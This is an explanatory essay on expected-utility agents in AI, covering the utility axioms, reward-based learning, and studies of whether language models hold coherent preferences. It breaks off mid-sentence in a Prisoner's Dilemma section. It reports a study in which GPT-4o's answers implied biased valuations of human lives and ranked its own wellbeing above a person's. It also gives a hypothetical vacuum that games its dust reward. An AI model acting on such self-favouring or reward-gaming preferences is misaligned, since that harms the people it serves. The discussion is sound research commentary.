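# Expected-utility agents in AI and the difficulty of defining everyone's welfare as their objective

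## The rational agent as AI defines it

In artificial intelligence, a rational agent is one that chooses the available action with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number assigned to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent ranks higher. An action's expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome if the agent takes that action. The definition specifies how an agent should choose given these numbers, but not where they come from or whose interests they reflect.

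In *Why and How Should Robots Behave Ethically?* (2016), Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, took his definition of a rational agent from the field's leading textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. He granted that a utility function can be as sophisticated as anyone likes, and could even give equal weight to the welfare of everyone in society. But in practice, he argued, designers typically define utility as the agent's own reward, and agents that maximise a self-centred utility can easily bring about very poor outcomes for themselves and for society. Kuipers repeated the point in *How Can We Trust a Robot?* (2018) and added that sophisticated utility measures are difficult to implement.

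It is easy to check mathematically that a utility function can include everyone's welfare. There is less evidence for the claim that AI researchers usually define utility more narrowly.

### Utility, reward and welfare

An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, counts people, robots, programs, corporations, nations and thermostats as agents. A policy is a rule that specifies what an agent does in each situation it may meet. An agent seldom knows what an action will lead to, so choosing an action amounts to choosing a lottery, meaning a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability. Leaving for the station at eight might be the lottery [0.9 : catch the train, 0.1 : miss it].

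People often use "utility", "reward" and "welfare" interchangeably, and much of the trouble over a welfare objective comes from conflating them in a design. Suppose Ana owns a robot vacuum cleaner that learns from experience. The manufacturer's software gives it one point of reward for each gram of dust it picks up, and training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Ana would rather have a dusty floor than a noisy vacuum while her baby naps. A function that assigns a higher number to the quiet afternoon than to the clean floor represents her utility. Her welfare is how well her life actually goes. If the dust is aggravating asthma she hasn't noticed, the noisy afternoon may be better for her even though she ranks it lower. A vacuum that learnt to tip out its bin and collect the same dust again would earn more reward without satisfying her preferences or improving her welfare.

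A social welfare function takes everyone's welfare levels and returns one number for ranking outcomes. Suppose the noisy afternoon leaves Ana, the baby and a neighbour who sleeps by day at levels 9, 9 and 1, and the quiet one leaves them at 6, 6 and 5. A function that adds the levels ranks the noisy afternoon higher, 19 to 17, but a function that returns only the worst-off person's level ranks the quiet one higher, 5 to 1.

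Kuipers is right about the mathematics, because nothing in the definition makes utility selfish. *Foundations of Computational Agents*, the textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, states that rationality puts no conditions on the form of the utility function. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) calls expected-utility maximisation the standard assumption in machine learning and AI safety about how agents pursue their goals, and notes that it fits any ranking of final outcomes. Economists, who had the concept first, are no stricter. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* quotes Kenneth Arrow's requirement that a description of the options include "everything that matters to the agent", and one of its examples is a man who would prefer that no hurricane strike Puerto Rico.

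### The formula, and one decision worked through

In the textbook notation that Kuipers uses, the expected utility of an action *a*, given evidence *e*, is

EU(a | e) = Σ P(RESULT(a) = s′ | a, e) × U(s′)

where the sum runs over every state of the world s′ that might result. P is the probability that the action leads to that state, and U(s′) is the state's utility. The rational agent works this out for each action and takes the one with the largest total.

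Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 12.1*, ask students to assign utilities between 0 and 100 to the outcomes of a delivery robot's choices. The robot can wear protective pads or not, and it can take a short route past some stairs or a longer one with less risk of an accident. Pads reduce severe damage to moderate damage but add weight. This gives four options and eight outcomes. The numbers here are invented, with a 25% chance of an accident on the short route and 5% on the long one.

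| Option | Utility if accident | Utility if none | Expected utility | With passers-by counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pads, short way | 40 | 90 | 77.5 | 72.5 |
| Pads, long way | 30 | 70 | 68 | 68 |
| No pads, short way | 0 | 100 | 75 | 70 |
| No pads, long way | 0 | 80 | 76 | 76 |

For the first row, the sum is 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 90 = 77.5, the highest of the four, so the robot puts on its pads and takes the stairs. These utilities cover only the robot and its errand. Now suppose that people also use the stairs and a falling robot may hurt one of them, so the designer subtracts 20 points from the utility of any accident there. The formula stays the same, but by the new totals in the last column, the robot should leave the pads off and take the long way round.

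Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, reads the basic formula more narrowly, as counting only outcomes for the agent making the choice. Effects on others then need their own term, and the agent should maximise the expected value of U − C, where C is the cost to other people. The two readings seem to differ only in where they count effects on others. If U ranks whole states of the world, it already covers the injured passer-by and should include the 20 points, whereas if U records only what the agent gets, the 20 points have to be subtracted separately as C. In both cases, somebody has to decide that an injury to a stranger is worth 20 points on a scale built for parcel deliveries, because the formula doesn't determine that value.

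### From Arnauld to the standard model

Russell traces the idea back to Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and take the end as given. In the seventeenth century the theologian and philosopher Antoine Arnauld added uncertainty, proposing that people act to maximise the expected value of the outcome.

If value means money, that advice fails in the St. Petersburg gamble, which Naudé recounts. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and pays out 2ⁿ dollars if that takes n tosses. Each possible length of the game adds one dollar to the expected prize (a half of 2, a quarter of 4, an eighth of 8, and so on), and the length has no limit, so the expected prize is infinite. Yet nobody would pay very much to play. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging the utility of the prizes instead. If utility is, for example, the base-2 logarithm of the prize, the game's expected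 utility is 2, the same as the utility of receiving four dollars for certain.

In Bernoulli's *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, the utility of a gain depends on the person who receives it and on their circumstances. Bernoulli observed that a poor man generally gets more utility than a rich man from the same gain, but he allowed for exceptions, such as a rich prisoner who has two thousand ducats and needs two thousand more to buy his freedom.

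In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern started from an agent's preferences among lotteries instead of from its utility. They proved that if those preferences meet a few consistency conditions, the agent behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function. Utility became a way to represent a ranking and no longer had to measure satisfaction.

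When AI took shape in the 1940s and 1950s, its researchers needed a definition of intelligence. Some tried to imitate human thinking, but according to Russell, the field settled on rationality, by which a machine is more intelligent the better its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. Russell calls the resulting approach the standard model, in which people define the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. Naudé says AI borrowed this idea of rationality from economics, and quotes the computer scientists David Parkes and Michael Wellman as saying that AI researchers are trying to build a "synthetic homo economicus", the perfectly rational agent of economic theory.

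The model covers methods that look very different. A route planner is a search program that takes a map, a cost for each stretch of road and a destination, and finds the sequence of turns with the lowest total cost. Its utility is the negative of that cost, and each lottery has a single outcome because every turn leads where the map shows. A heating controller also minimises a cost function, such as the squared gap between the actual and desired temperature, summed over the day, plus a charge for fuel. When the weather is uncertain, it minimises the expected cost. A program that sorts images fits the model too, since, as Naudé points out, minimising the expected number of wrong labels is equivalent to maximising a utility.

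Reinforcement learning is the branch in which agents learn by trial and error, and there the objective arrives as a stream of numbers. The designer supplies a reward function and a discount factor, usually a little below one, that shrinks later rewards. The agent learns a policy that maximises the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the r's are the rewards at successive steps and γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 at the third step counts for 8.1. In this branch the agent's utility simply is its own reward, added up, unless the designer does something about it. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats that sum as one utility function among many. The paper extends AIXI, an idealised reinforcement learner that serves as a mathematical model of general intelligence, to other utility functions, on the ground that decision theory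 should admit as wide a class of them as possible.

Russell includes economists among those who share the standard model, and says they maximise the utility of individuals "or the welfare of groups". The model has therefore always allowed a designer who had a social welfare function to use it as an agent's objective.

This picture should be applied to present-day systems with caution, for two reasons. First, frontier models are now trained mainly by next-token prediction, in which the model learns to continue a text, although *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* notes that reinforcement learning still plays an important role. Second, a system trained on a reward need not end up pursuing it, so "the agent's own reward" describes what the designers optimised much more reliably than what the finished system pursues. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, an introduction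 for mathematicians, warns that trained agents often do not adopt the reward function as their effective utility function, especially where the conditions of use differ from those of training.

Levine also describes an alternative to the utility maximiser. No real agent has the computing power to maximise expected utility exactly over every possible future, and some neuroscientists instead describe agents as predictors that act to make their predictions come true. In Levine's example, the goal is a probability distribution concentrated tightly around normal body temperature, so being chilled is surprising and the agent reaches for a coat. The two models are similar, because the logarithm of the goal distribution, summed over time, works as a utility function. The difference is that the predictor also values information directly. A designer who built agents this way would still have to choose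 the goal distribution, and could still choose one that takes no account of anyone else.

### What alignment papers assume

Kuipers offered no count to support "in practice". The nearest count covers a narrower field, value alignment, which is research on getting AI systems to act in accordance with human values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, audited 94 papers from this field. They started from four heavily cited works on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a score learned from people's comparisons of its outputs. They gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite those four, sorted them by citation count, and removed those that mention value alignment only in passing. They limited the final set to 94 partly because of how much the five annotators, all co-authors, could read. Two annotators scored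 each paper on a list of questions.

By their count, 87% of the papers use utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly, and 91% do not identify a specific group of people whose values the system should follow. About 79% never define values, and 82% use preferences as a proxy for them.

The annotators agreed with one another less than the article's text suggests. The text gives average agreement as around 85%, but the fifteen rows of the article's own agreement table average about 70%. Agreement was higher on the two questions that matter most here, at 84.2% on utility maximisation and 80.1% on whether a paper states whose values it means. However, raw agreement can be misleadingly high when most answers are the same. Two people who each ticked "yes" for a random 87% of papers would agree about 77% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement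 is perfect, is 0.365 for the utility question and 0.302 for the other. Kappa tends to understate agreement on such lopsided questions, and a version adjusted for that gives 0.685 and 0.601. The majorities are large enough that this much noise wouldn't overturn them, but the exact percentages are probably unreliable.

The sampling is a bigger problem for the 87%. Standard RLHF fits a reward function to people's comparisons and then trains the model to score highly on it, so any paper that uses RLHF involves maximising an expected score. Smart and colleagues concede this and call the figure "not surprising". The sample didn't fully determine the result, since a paper can cite the four works to attack them or to propose something else. But researchers who build agents around explicit rules or social norms have little reason to cite any of the four, so their work would hardly appear in the sample.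 The 87% therefore describes the literature around RLHF up to 2024. It is also weak evidence for Kuipers's complaint, because the question was whether a paper's method maximises a utility, and in RLHF the score being maximised comes from other people's judgements.

The 91% is more informative, because RLHF doesn't prevent an author from saying whose judgements those are. *Foundations of Computational Agents* warns programmers to know the answer. When a company sells a diagnostic program to a doctor, the advice might follow the values of the patient, the doctor, the seller, whoever pays the bill, or society at large. One of the four works the audit started from, a 2022 paper by Long Ouyang and colleagues on training language models to follow instructions, does say that its procedure fitted OpenAI's GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers".

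## What the expected-utility theorem proves and what it leaves open

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is the usual justification for calling an agent rational when it maximises expected utility. Its four axioms require an agent's preferences among lotteries to be consistent with one another. They don't restrict what the preferences are about, so an agent that cares about nobody else can satisfy all four.

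### The four axioms

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) explains the axioms using an apple, a banana and some chocolate. Suppose Ana is choosing among these foods, and she likes chocolate best and the banana least. In the formulas below, L, M and N are lotteries, which include guaranteed outcomes. L ≽ M means she likes L at least as much as M, and L ~ M means she likes them equally. The lottery pL + (1 − p)N gives L with probability p and N otherwise.

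- Completeness: for any L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both. Ana may like two foods equally, but she may not call them incomparable.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N. Ana likes chocolate more than the apple and the apple more than the banana, so she has to like chocolate more than the banana.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M ≽ N, then some probability p makes pL + (1 − p)N ~ M. Imagine a weighted coin that gives chocolate on heads and the banana on tails. At some weighting, Ana likes tossing it exactly as much as having the apple.
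- Independence: L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N, for any p above 0 and up to 1. Take two coins with the same weighting that both give chocolate on tails. If Ana likes apples more than bananas, she must prefer the coin that gives an apple on heads to the one that gives a banana.

If the worst outcome is death, continuity implies that Ana would accept some chance of dying, perhaps one in a trillion, to get chocolate instead of an apple. People accept a small risk of death when they cross a road to buy chocolate. An agent that refused this risk, however small, would be ranking its objectives in strict order, as some proposed AI designs do, and no utility function of this kind could represent its preferences.

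Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend independence by imagining that the coin has already landed but nobody has looked. If it shows tails, Ana's choice of coin makes no difference, and if it shows heads, she is better off with the apple.

### How to build the utilities

The proof constructs the utility function from the best and worst outcomes. Suppose there is a fourth outcome, getting nothing, which Ana likes least. Chocolate, her favorite, has a utility of 1, and getting nothing has a utility of 0. By continuity, there is some gamble between chocolate and nothing that Ana likes exactly as much as the apple. If that gamble gives her a 0.8 chance of chocolate, the apple's utility is 0.8. Suppose the same procedure gives the banana a utility of 0.5.

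Ana now chooses between the banana and a fair coin toss that gives the apple on heads and nothing on tails. The apple is worth the same to her as a 0.8 chance of chocolate, and by the independence axiom we can substitute one for the other. The toss then becomes a 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 chance of chocolate. The banana is worth a 0.5 chance, so she takes the banana. Every lottery similarly reduces to a chance of the best outcome, and that chance is the lottery's expected utility. Since Ana always prefers the larger chance, she chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four axioms.

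The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. Any function au + b, with a above zero, represents the same preferences as u, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit represent the same temperatures. But the theorem fixes more than the order of the outcomes, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows. A walker is deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. She assigns 10 to staying dry with her hands free, 5 to staying dry but carrying the umbrella, and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4, so she takes it. With utilities of 8, 4 and 2, the order of the outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella is now better, by 4.4 to 4, so the two sets of numbers represent different preferences. If we instead double the original numbers and add 3, taking the umbrella is still better,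 by 13 to 11.

The relative sizes of the gaps between a person's utilities are meaningful, but the zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary. Because they can be chosen separately for each person, the theorem gives no basis for deciding whether Ana's utility of 0.8 is more or less than her neighbour's 0.5.

### What a utility function can contain

Suppose two people each find $100 and can keep it, split it with a stranger or give it all away. The selfish one assigns these outcomes utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0, while the altruist assigns them 0, 0.6 and 1. Both satisfy the axioms. If they can either split the money or toss a coin to decide whether to keep it all or give it all away, both choose to split it, because its utility of 0.6 is higher than the coin toss's expected utility of 0.5.

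The theorem leaves open whether an agent has a utility function inside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from several philosophers, including Jean Hampton and Lyle Zynda. If someone's choices fit expected-utility maximisation with probabilities that obey the laws of probability, they also fit some other rule with probabilities that break those laws. Choices alone can't show which description is correct. Researchers who fit a utility function to a language model's answers therefore still have to check whether it explains anything else the model does.

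The theorem also does not explain where the probabilities come from, since von Neumann and Morgenstern took them as given. Leonard Savage later derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences among actions, but his proof requires those actions to include some very strange ones, such as one that would bring total bliss in every possible state of the world, including those in which a meteor has wiped out humanity.

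### Does breaking the axioms cost anything?

One argument for maximising expected utility is that it works well in the long run. Over many independent gambles, the average utility per gamble will very probably be close to the expected utility of a single gamble. This argument is strong for a casino but weak for somebody who may choose a career only once or twice.

The better-known argument is that anyone who breaks the axioms can be exploited. Suppose Ana prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to chocolate, and chocolate to an apple. She has an apple. A dealer offers her chocolate for the apple and a cent, then a banana for the chocolate and a cent, then the apple for the banana and a cent. She accepts each trade because she prefers what she gets, and ends up with the apple she started with and three cents less. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*,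 point out that if an AI system with circular preferences trades on someone's behalf, that person loses the money.

The argument depends on several premises. Ana must be willing to pay something for each swap, which is fairly easy to grant. There must be a dealer who knows her preferences and keeps making offers, which is more likely in an automated market than at home. The weakest premise is that she judges each offer on its own. If she foresees all three offers, she knows that accepting them would leave her with the same apple and less money, so she can turn down the first. Finally, the loss must be a reason for her to change her preferences, when perhaps she could just plan better.

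Levine extends the argument to AI by reasoning that exploitable agents lose out to competitors over time, so the survivors tend to look like maximisers even if nobody designed them that way. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* expresses scepticism about arguments that optimisation weeds out everything except expected-utility maximisers, and cites criticism by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales. Ana's losses also count only against circular preferences, so completeness and independence need separate arguments.

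### Incomplete and circular preferences

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an electrician named Jane has never thought about whether she would rather be a singer or an astronaut. She prefers neither career, but she isn't indifferent between them either. If she were, a $100 bonus for singing would make her prefer it, and it doesn't. Bowling and colleagues also distinguish liking two things equally from having no preference between them, and mention justice and mercy as virtues that may be impossible to compare.

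A dealer could try to exploit Jane too. If she starts with singing and the $100 bonus, she might agree to swap that for being an astronaut, since she prefers neither, and then to swap being an astronaut for singing without the bonus, which would leave her $100 worse off. But she can prevent this by never accepting an option that she ranks below one she has already given up. This policy doesn't require her to compare the two careers, so the threat of exploitation doesn't show that her preferences must be complete.

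Defenders of the axiom often fall back on a weaker requirement, that it must be *possible* to complete Jane's preferences without dropping any she already has. A utility function then still exists, but it is not unique even after its zero and unit are fixed, because some ways of completing her preferences rank singing highest and others rank it lowest. In effect, Jane has a set of utility functions, and some AI designs use such sets deliberately.

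This reply doesn't work for the philosopher Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who is attached to a machine with a dial that runs from 0, which is painless, to 1,000, which is agony. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, he can never turn the dial back, and he gets $10,000 for each step up. It seems reasonable for him to want each next step, and also to prefer 0 to 1,000. No added preferences can turn this into a consistent ranking. The case is a counterexample to transitivity, but it also supports the exploitation argument, because accepting a thousand offers that all looked good leaves him with ten million dollars and pain that no money makes up for.

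### Allais and independence

The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known challenge to the independence axiom in 1953. It concerns choices between lotteries in which a ticket numbered from 1 to 100 decides the prize.

| Lottery | Tickets 1–10 | Ticket 11 | Tickets 12–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| B | $500 million | nothing | $100 million |
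| C | $100 million | $100 million | nothing |
| D | $500 million | nothing | nothing |

It seems reasonable to choose A over B, since A is a guaranteed fortune. It also seems reasonable to choose D over C, since a 10% chance of $500 million looks better than an 11% chance of $100 million. But no utility function allows both. If x, y and z are the utilities of $500 million, $100 million and nothing, then A beats B exactly when

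0.11y > 0.10x + 0.01z

and C beats D under exactly the same condition. Tickets 12 to 100 give the same prize within each pair, so by independence they shouldn't affect the choice.

A dealer can exploit these preferences if the agent learns about the draw in two stages. Suppose that, on hearing that the ticket is between 1 and 11, the agent would take a certain $100 million over a 10-in-11 chance of $500 million. The dealer starts it with C, and it pays a small fee to switch to D. If the ticket turns out to be between 1 and 11, it pays again to switch to the certain $100 million, which C would have given it anyway. If the ticket is higher, it has paid the first fee for nothing. If the agent would take the gamble instead, the dealer can exploit it the same way by starting it with B and selling it A. As with Ana's fruit, an agent that plans ahead can escape, either by refusing the first switch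 or by keeping D whatever it hears. An agent that keeps D lets its choice after the draw depend on prizes it can no longer win, and philosophers disagree about whether that is reasonable.

Savage responded that the Allais preferences are irrational. Lara Buchak instead accepts them as rational and rejects expected utility as a complete theory of rationality. Her theory adds a parameter for each agent's attitude to risk, and expected-utility maximisation is the special case where that parameter has one particular setting.

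Other writers keep the axioms and describe the outcomes differently. Drawing ticket 11 in lottery B means getting nothing after almost having $100 million, and the disappointment may make that worse than getting nothing in lottery D. If so, the two outcomes have different utilities and the contradiction disappears. John Broome warned that with enough redescription, any behaviour satisfies the axioms. He proposed that two outcomes may be ranked differently only if they differ in a way that justifies preferring one of them. That restores some content to the theory, but someone must then judge, without help from the axioms, which differences justify a preference.

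### From utility to a sum of rewards

An outcome can be a whole history, meaning everything an agent observes and does from start to finish. The theorem gives each history one number, but a reinforcement learner needs a reward at each step, and those rewards must add up to that number. According to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, this is always possible, because anything we might mean by a goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward. In 2022, two papers identified the conditions preferences must meet for that to be true.

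If the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, the four axioms are enough. Bowling and colleagues set the reward for each step equal to the change that step makes in the utility of the history, so the rewards add up to the right total. But calculating such a reward may require a perfect memory, and reinforcement learning normally uses rewards that depend only on the latest step.

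Some ordinary goals don't fit that form. Suppose a robot hands out one apple a day and its owner wants Ana and Ben to get equal numbers. Each apple should then go to whoever didn't get the last one. No fixed pair of rewards for "apple to Ana" and "apple to Ben" can produce this alternation, because Ben's reward would have to be higher than Ana's on some days and lower on others. The designer can fix this by adding a running tally to what the robot observes, but has to realise that the robot needs one.

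Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh rule out such cases with an axiom they call memorylessness: how an agent ranks the possible futures from a given state must not depend on how it got there. They prove that preferences satisfy this and the original four axioms exactly when the utility of a step t followed by a future τ has the form

u(t, then τ) = r(t) + m(t) × u(τ)

where r(t) is a reward and m(t) is a positive multiplier on everything that comes later. This is more general than standard reinforcement learning, and getting to a plain sum of rewards takes a stronger axiom, additivity.

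Bowling and colleagues use a different fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It requires that putting the same step t in front of two futures shrinks the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1. When γ(t) is 1, an agent facing two equally likely futures doesn't mind which of them the extra step delays. They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when

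u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

for every step t and history h. If γ is the same below-one number for every step, this is the familiar discounted sum. The theorem thus makes the discount factor part of the goal, though in practice engineers often adjust it to make training work better. Bowling and colleagues also extend the result to goals that belong to a designer and not to the agent. A designer with a social welfare function could therefore write it as a reward, provided that the designer's preferences over histories pass all five tests.

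Utilities worked out for single decisions shouldn't be used as rewards, because adding them up can give the wrong choice over a series of decisions. *Remarks on Utility in Repeated Bets* (Megiddo, 2023) considers someone choosing between $400 for certain and a coin toss for $1,000. If the utility of x dollars is ln(1 + x), this person takes the $400, which has a utility of 5.99, over the toss, which has an expected utility of 3.45. If we added up these utilities over a hundred such choices, taking the $400 every time would have the highest total. But a hundred payments of $400 come to $40,000, which has a utility of 10.60, while a hundred tosses bring in $50,000 on average, exceed $40,000 about 97% of the time, and have an expected utility of about 10.81. Megiddo argues that anyone would switch to the tosses if there were enough of them. That is too strong, because someone whose dislike of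 a gamble doesn't depend on how much they already have would refuse the whole series, but the logarithmic example is enough to show that adding up the utilities can give the wrong choice.

### Do language models have coherent utilities?

Nobody writes a utility function into a language model, so it takes experiments to find out whether one describes its choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They gave the model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked in both orders and pooled the answers. Then they fitted an average utility μ and a variance σ² to each outcome, so that the probability of choosing x over y was

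P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Outcomes end up far apart if the model nearly always picks the same one, and close together if it wavers.

In the largest models, preferences were circular (A over B, B over C, and C over A) in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes. Random answers would produce circles a quarter of the time. The fitted utilities come from how consistently a model chooses, not from lotteries between the best and worst outcomes, so lotteries provide a separate test. Mazeika and colleagues had the models compare gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with other outcomes. They checked whether each gamble's utility matched the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities, and the mismatch shrank as models became more capable. More capable models also had a smaller mismatch when they had to supply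 the probabilities themselves, for example by comparing a Democratic win in the 2028 presidential election with wins by particular candidates. In that test, the correlation between the mismatch and a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was −0.68. When the models answered open questions in free text, the largest chose their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

Some of these coherent utilities were appalling. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life and that it valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's.

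Later work supports the basic pattern. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, so that their choices had at least some consequence. More capable models again had stronger preferences and fewer circular ones. They also mention concurrent research by Yamin and colleagues that found only moderate coherence. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models and correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting. An earlier test of ten Llama models, *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025), found few violations of transitivity, which were most common when the prompt gave the chances of winning as percentages.

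Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found that models often lacked a consistent ranking. They asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two moral violations was worse. Across the models there were 60 sets of questions, each comparing seven moral principles in pairs. The answers fitted a single ranking in only 36 sets, and in only 8 when the model was required to favour the higher-ranked violation at least 90% of the time.

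The figure of 36 is weaker evidence against *Utility Engineering* than it first appears. Seven principles make 35 triples, and a set fails if even one triple is circular. If each triple had an independent 1% chance of being circular, about 70% of sets would pass, not far above the 60% that did. With random answers, fewer than one set in 400 would pass.

The effect of order is a more serious problem. When Wasson and colleagues swapped which violation came first, the ranking or the pattern of failures changed in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, the swap alone moved physical harm from the worst violation to the second least bad in Grok's ranking. After they averaged over orders and levels of severity, four of the five models seemed to share almost the same sensible ranking, but it matched none of the individual sets. Mazeika and colleagues also pooled both orders. Pooling may reveal a real tendency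 despite the order effect, but a model in use is given its options in only one order.

Buchanan and Foster found a similar mixture in twelve models choosing between investment portfolios. After they corrected for position, the models always respected clear improvements in return and risk, and their transitivity scores ran from 0.857 to 1. But adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse changed the odds between the original two. On an index where 1 means no change, the models scored between 0.122 and 0.920. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, which concerns the effect of other available options and is different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which concerns mixing lotteries.

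*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested all four of the original axioms. Models that reasoned before answering complied with the axioms more than models that answered immediately, which often violated them. Wasson and colleagues turned reasoning off, and Buchanan and Foster accepted only a single-token answer, so both studies may understate how coherent the models are when they can reason before choosing.

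Whether these utilities motivate models is a separate question. Zhou and Ackerman had models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that if their work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The model had ranked that outcome high in half the cases and low in the other half. Judges who couldn't see the incentive preferred the high-ranked version 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. Urging the model to do well improved the work in 25 of the 28. The incentive did have some effect, because models produced worse work when the prize would fund something harmful. A model might still act on its rankings when it has to choose between options, as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, even if it doesn't write a better essay when the prize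 would fund an outcome it ranked high.

Designers can also deliberately train a utility function into a model. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned a small Llama model towards each of two levels of risk aversion, one close to neutral, and its portfolio choices then closely matched the targets. The whole utility function was a formula with one adjustable number, and the experimenters already knew what value they wanted.

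## Why utility usually means the agent's own reward, and what follows

An agent's "own utility" can mean its ranking of outcomes, whatever that ranking takes into account, or its own payoff, such as the money, points or reward it receives. The altruist who gives away all of her $100 gets the outcome she ranks highest but ends up with a payoff of zero. The expected-utility theorem is about rankings, but in practice people often use a payoff where the theory calls for a ranking.

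### From a ranking to a payoff

Textbooks on systems with several agents define self-interest by how an agent ranks outcomes. Yoav Shoham and Kevin Leyton-Brown's *Multiagent Systems* (2008) warns that self-interested agents don't necessarily care only about themselves. *Self-Interested Agents and Utility Theory*, a set of lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, defines a self-interested agent as one that has its own description of the states of the world it likes and acts on that description. The *Multiagent Systems* chapter in the second edition of Poole and Mackworth's textbook assumes that each agent has its own utility and acts to maximise it. All three definitions cover an agent that likes outcomes in which everybody does well.

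The meaning of "utility" shifts when a modeller has to assign numbers to outcomes. A description of a situation rarely includes anyone's full ranking, but it usually includes dollars, points or years in prison, so the modeller uses those. "Maximise your own utility" then means "get as many dollars as you can", although the formula hasn't changed. Kuipers (2022), in *Trust and Cooperation*, notes that the theorem can't guarantee that an agent's utility function is the one in the problem statement. In reinforcement learning, an agent's utility is defined as the sum of its own rewards.

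### Why designers settle for the payoff

Kuipers gives two reasons, from his experience of the field, why utility usually means the agent's own reward. The first is the influence of recreational games, which he says inspired game theory. In chess, a player's own payoff is the right objective. If a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the two players' payoffs always add up to zero, so a program that gave its opponent's payoff equal weight would rate every result the same and have no basis for choosing good moves. Kuipers accepts selfish utility for entertainment games and perhaps for war, but he objects that the habit carried over to society, where people's interests conflict only in part.

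His other reason is the time and effort involved. Expected utility is quick to calculate from a short list of outcomes with one number each, but drawing up that list is slow even for one person. In Kuipers's example of medical decisions, an analyst has to list the possible outcomes, search the literature for their probabilities, interview the patient at length about how much each outcome matters, and then check how far errors in these estimates would change the answer. A welfare objective needs numbers like these for everyone the decision affects. The difficulty is mostly in getting them, since a computer can add them up instantly.

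Three further reasons are inferences from how designers build these systems. A reinforcement learner receives one stream of rewards. When several learners share an environment, the simplest extension is to give each its own stream. A designer could instead send every learner the sum of all rewards, but with a hundred learners, each would struggle to tell how much its own action changed the sum.

Other agents' payoffs are also hard to observe. A delivery robot can count its own parcels, but it can't see how much a passer-by minds stepping into the road to avoid it. Asking doesn't fully solve this, because people may gain by exaggerating. According to the UBC slides, sharing out resources is easy when everyone wants the same thing but difficult in competitive settings, "because people can lie".

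Finally, most agents work for somebody. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which many AI assistants share an online service with a limit on total requests. Each assistant can send as many requests as possible for its own user or hold back to keep the service fast for everyone. The assistants are anonymous and can't negotiate, and they decide too quickly for their users to approve each request. The example suggests, but doesn't show, that serving an owner leads designers to define utility narrowly. If so, this reason would outlast the others, because a company selling an assistant would want it to favour the buyer even if everyone's welfare became easy to measure.

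### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game

Suppose the police question you and your partner in crime separately and offer each of you the same deal. In Kuipers's version, if neither of you testifies against the other, you each get one year in prison. If you both testify, you each get three. If only one of you testifies, that person goes free and the other gets four years. Each person's utility is minus the number of years they serve.

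| | Partner stays silent | Partner testifies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You stay silent | −1, −1 | −4, 0 |
| You testify | 0, −4 | −3, −3 |

Let p be the probability that your partner stays silent. Your expected utility is

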